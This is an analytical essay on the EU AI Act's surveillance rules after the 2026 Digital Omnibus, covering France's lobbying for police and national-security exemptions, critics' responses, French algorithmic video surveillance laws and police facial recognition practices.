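The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It left the national security exclusion and the existing surveillance bans unchanged. It added bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines remain the reference for the surveillance bans. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that they do not cover the new bans.

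The Omnibus's main effect on surveillance was to delay the high-risk duties for police and border systems to 2 December 2027. If a system is already on the market by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make it comply, unless its design changes significantly before that. The Omnibus applies this grace period to every unit of the same type and model, so a police force could buy a system in 2028 and use it for two years before the high-risk duties applied, provided the supplier had first sold that model before December 2027.

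The conditions for live facial recognition are in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. One of them is an impact assessment "as provided for in Article 27", but Article 27 is among the delayed provisions. Police probably still have to carry out the assessment, although the detailed rules for it are not yet in force.

Enforcement is also uneven. A year after the bans took effect, responsibility for them was scattered among many authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

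The delay most clearly affects emotion recognition by police and border guards, which for now is neither banned nor subject to the high-risk duties.

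## How did governments and critics respond, and what have governments done since?

France, Greece, Portugal and Italy did not answer Investigate Europe's request for comment before publication. France gave its explanation a week later, when its foreign minister answered a question in the National Assembly.

### What the foreign minister told parliament

In a question to Élisabeth Borne, prime minister during the 2023 negotiations, Bernalicis accused the government of secretly working to allow live biometric recognition in public whenever it considered national security, including public order, to be at stake. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who had been digital minister in 2023, answered instead.

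Barrot did not dispute the reporting. He confirmed that France had asked for "dérogations" (exemptions) and gave two reasons for opposing parts of the Act. He said these provisions would have left France and Europe dependent on American and Chinese AI tools for years, and that the EU institutions were taking over national security, which belongs to the member states.

Barrot based the second reason on subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't achieve an aim well enough alone. A firmer legal basis is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, governments never gave the EU the power to regulate how an intelligence agency uses AI, so it doesn't matter who would do it better. There is also a practical argument. The Act's supervisors can demand technical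 documents about a system, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the rules mean. If the Act covered intelligence work, outsiders would gain a say over methods that states keep secret even from allies. A government that accepted this in one law would find it harder to object in the next, which may be why Barrot said France asks for such exemptions "systematically".

The digital rights organisation Access Now argues in *The EU AI Act* that the exemption goes beyond what the treaties allow, and the Court's data retention rulings give that argument some support. Article 4(2) lists "maintaining law and order" among the state functions that the EU must respect, but it makes only national security the sole responsibility of member states. It therefore supports an exclusion for intelligence services much better than it supports France's demands for the police, such as a longer list of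 crimes for live facial recognition. The EU already regulates police work in other laws, including its directive on police use of personal data.

Barrot left most of the specific accusations unanswered. He did not mention the French letter about searching for people by signs of religion or politics, or say whether France had wanted public order to count as national security. Bernalicis also accused ministers of lying when they told parliament in 2023 that they did not want to develop biometric recognition. This could be consistent with the letter if the government only wanted to keep the option open, but Barrot didn't argue that. When Bernalicis concluded that the government would let the state keep files on people's ethnicity, religion, politics and union membership, Barrot called out "Non !" and Bernalicis's speaking time ran out.

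In a written question of 20 May 2025, Bernalicis asked which companies had helped prepare France's position on the AI Act and what role they had played. This matters because Barrot's first reason was industrial. Bernalicis also asked about the government's plans for algorithmic video surveillance and facial recognition. The Assembly's record showed no answer in July 2025, and it is unclear whether the ministry has replied since.

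### The critics' case

Sarah Chander, co-founder of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, told Maggiore and colleagues that the Act was "a pro-industry instrument" meant to speed up Europe's AI market. Barrot, by contrast, complained that parts of the Act would hold European industry back. Neither claim explains why police in particular needed exemptions.

The Good Lobby (2025), an advocacy organisation, criticised the exemptions six days after the article appeared. Its post mostly restates the article, including the mistaken claim that police will be "free" to categorise people, so it isn't independent support for the reporting.

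European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, is a more useful critic, but the article quotes only a warning it gave in 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act. In May 2024, EDRi called the final text "disappointingly full of holes" on biometric mass surveillance in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), though it also saw "silver linings". Later that month, in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), EDRi acknowledged that the Act bans live facial recognition by police in principle, but worried that wide exceptions could make the technology legitimate.

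That worry is plausible politically, since a government can present a use that the EU expressly permits as normal, but it is weaker legally because the exceptions for live identification still depend on national law. EDRi's campaign Reclaim Your Face drew a similar conclusion and wanted to keep the Act's loopholes out of national laws. In November 2025, EDRi published *The AI Act isn't enough*, in which its Slovenian affiliate Danes je nov dan recommended stricter national safeguards and warned that the exemptions for national security and policing could enable mass surveillance of protests.

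Governments mainly responded to calls for wider bans by arguing that bans are too blunt and safeguards are enough. Ella Jakubowska, then a senior policy adviser at EDRi, described this argument in *EU governments' hypocrisy is on full display over dangerous police AI*, written as the negotiations neared their end, and objected that the same governments were also trying to escape the safeguards. Her criticism is fair for the national security exclusion, but less fair for live facial recognition by ordinary police, where governments accepted several conditions.

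The civil society letter *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), published by the European Network Against Racism, argued against the exclusion on 28 November, a day before the ambassadors met. It warned that authorities could use a blanket exemption to claim that policing and border control should also be exempt from important protections. Barrot's treaty argument answers the objection to excluding intelligence work, but not the concern that authorities would stretch the exemption to cover other work.

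Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, focused on secrecy. In April 2025, *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* described a "silicon curtain of secrecy" around police AI. Barrot did not address the secrecy. But some of Statewatch's claims go too far. It says that high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities have a "total exemption" until at least 2031, but the Act's long grace periods cover only systems already in use or on the market by certain dates. It also says that the Act gives no protection to people applying for visas from abroad. Those applicants may lack some individual rights under the Act, but an EU authority that uses high-risk software to assess them will still have duties.

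EDRi has become more critical since the EU amended the Act. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (June 2026) said that the Parliament and the Council should never have agreed to reopen the Act. EDRi credited them with keeping a requirement that companies register systems they themselves judge not to be high-risk. But companies will have to publish less information about those systems, which will make the systems harder to track.

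### Algorithmic video surveillance in France

Maggiore and colleagues link France's lobbying to its law of 19 May 2023 for the Paris Olympics, which allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance. The software scans camera images for predefined events, such as an abandoned bag or a crowd surge, and alerts an operator. The law excluded facial recognition.

The trial is less closely connected to the AI Act than the article suggests. The Act's ban on live identification doesn't cover software that detects an event without identifying anyone, so France needed no exemption to run the trial. French law authorizes the trial and sets its limits, including an end date that has changed repeatedly.

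| Date | Step | End of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Olympics law authorises the trial | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down an extension to 2027 | Already past |
| By June 2026 | A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics revives the trial | 31 December 2027 |
| August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upholds most of the RIPOST law | 31 December 2030 |

The Council struck down the 2025 extension on procedural grounds, although Bernalicis said in his written question that it had done so in the name of fundamental principles. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group that opposes the technology, noted in a later submission to the Council that legislators had added the extension to a transport security bill with which it did not have even an indirect link. The ruling left Parliament free to pass the extension again in a more suitable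 bill, and Parliament has since done so.

RIPOST is a wide-ranging public order law that also deals with illegal raves and dangerous driving. In June 2026, the National Assembly's law committee adopted K/Bidi and Faucillon's *Amendement N° CL513* (2026), which deleted the article extending the trial. The government restored the article two weeks later through *Amendement N° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026). The extension also survived the Constitutional Council's review. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported on 14 August that the Council had upheld most of the law but struck down several provisions.

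The new law also widens the trial, which the 2023 law limited to sporting, recreational and cultural events and the transport serving them. The government's amendment added other events, such as an international political summit, and places listed by the interior minister, such as tourist sites. The stated purpose is still to prevent terrorism or serious harm to people's safety. The government argued that testing the software in more varied settings would make the final evaluation more useful.

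La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls this a strategy of small steps. It points out that authorities had already found such risks at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches, and that an official evaluation committee had doubted the software's usefulness. Seven years of use in a growing number of places is hard to describe as an experiment. The group says authorities can now approve the surveillance for up to three months at a time and renew it for as long as the threat lasts. A prefect could therefore keep it running at a busy station almost permanently.

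Parliament has not accepted every proposal. In February 2026, the Assembly approved a separate trial to detect theft in shops, according to The Connexion's *New law proposed in France would widen the use of ‘smart’ CCTV*. That bill has since stalled, and a joint committee of both chambers kept the same measure out of RIPOST. La Quadrature du Net says that many shops use such software anyway, although France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority consider it illegal. In May 2026, Senator Pierre-Jean Verzelen proposed making algorithmic video surveillance generally available. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) records only that the bill went to the Senate's law committee.

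Another part of RIPOST lets intelligence services use algorithms to analyse car movements recorded by number plate readers. The AI Act's national security exclusion may well cover this, but the Act's surveillance bans would probably not have stopped it even without the exclusion, because number plates aren't biometric data.

### Facial recognition without a legal basis

On 14 November 2023, ten days before France sent its text about religious and political symbols to the Council, Disclose reported that French police had used video analysis software from the Israeli company BriefCam since 2015. The software could search footage for people by various criteria and included facial recognition. Disclose said police were actively using the facial recognition, according to La Quadrature du Net's *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law*.

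The report led the CNIL, France's data protection authority, to investigate. The CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) confirmed much of the report. The interior ministry had used video analysis software since 2015, but the national police did not file the required declaration until a month after Disclose's article. The ministry had also failed to assess the software's effect on people's privacy before using it.

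The CNIL found one illegal use of facial recognition, in a search of footage from the summer 2023 riots. That finding is much narrower than Disclose's claim, but doesn't disprove it. The gendarmerie told inspectors that it had used the function only once. The inspectors couldn't check this because the gendarmerie had removed the equipment two months before their visit. The police chief had banned facial recognition modules in February 2023, but the CNIL found that some services could still, in theory, switch on functions resembling biometric identification.

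In April 2025, left-wing deputies cited the affair in a bill to ban facial recognition altogether, *Proposition de loi visant à l’interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale* (Martin, Panot and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that no decision or sanction had followed. They overlooked the CNIL's formal notice of five months earlier, though the CNIL did not fine the ministry.

Disclose reported a more widespread practice in March 2026. Since 2022, officers had been able to photograph someone in the street and use their work phones to compare the face with a police criminal records database. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec's *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* states that the database held more than 24 million files on people in February 2022, 8 million of them anonymised. A police inspectorate report had warned in 2023 that officers used it "very frequently" during identity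 checks. Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* gives 375,000 queries in 2019 and nearly a million in 2024, but gives no figure for how many were illegal.

In another written question, *Reconnaissance faciale policière*, Bernalicis quoted the interior minister as replying that the practice "is not legal". The practice apparently continued, as a later question in the Assemblée nationale described a video from 19 May 2026 in which a Paris officer seemed to be engaging in it. Several officers told journalists that they had received no recent instruction to stop.

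The AI Act authorised none of this. The BriefCam searches that the CNIL examined predate the Act's bans, and the CNIL relied on French data protection law. For the phone searches, recital 33 of the Act leaves countries free to allow identification during a check, but French law doesn't allow officers to use facial recognition this way. The phone searches support both sides of the dispute between Ekker and van Brakel, because the gap in the Act did not make them legal but officers carried them out anyway.

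### Other governments and the letter of January 2026

Chander returned to the subject with Caterina Rodelli of Access Now in *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* (Rodelli and Chander, 2025). They pointed to Austria, which had used facial recognition to track climate activists, and to Hungary, which had legalised its use at Pride marches. They wrote that European legislators had "ratified" these abuses.

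Hungary was one of the eight governments that supported France on national security, but its case doesn't fit that charge well. Three civil liberties organisations have asked the Commission to reprimand Hungary for violating the AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability*. If they are right, the Act forbids what Hungary did, and Hungary had not invoked the national security exclusion when the article was written. The Act doesn't require governments to announce that they are using the exclusion, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that they aren't.

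Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground* reported that in the Czech Republic, another of the eight countries, a digital rights group accused the interior ministry of trying to get around the Act with a plan to legalise biometric surveillance at airports.

Governments have also tried to influence how the Commission interprets the Act. In January 2026, 23 of the 27 member states backed a letter asking it to specifically consider police uses of AI such as biometric identification. According to *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the letter said that guidelines on the Act should not undermine law enforcement capabilities. Ireland led the effort, although it can opt out of the Act's rules on live identification by police.

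Civil society groups had asked for the opposite a year earlier. Statewatch's *EU human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines* described their call for guidelines that would clarify the bans and prevent unlawful mass biometric surveillance. The guidelines aren't binding, but police forces and supervisors will probably follow them. Unlike France's camera laws, the letter was a direct attempt to keep or widen the leeway that governments had won in the AI Act.
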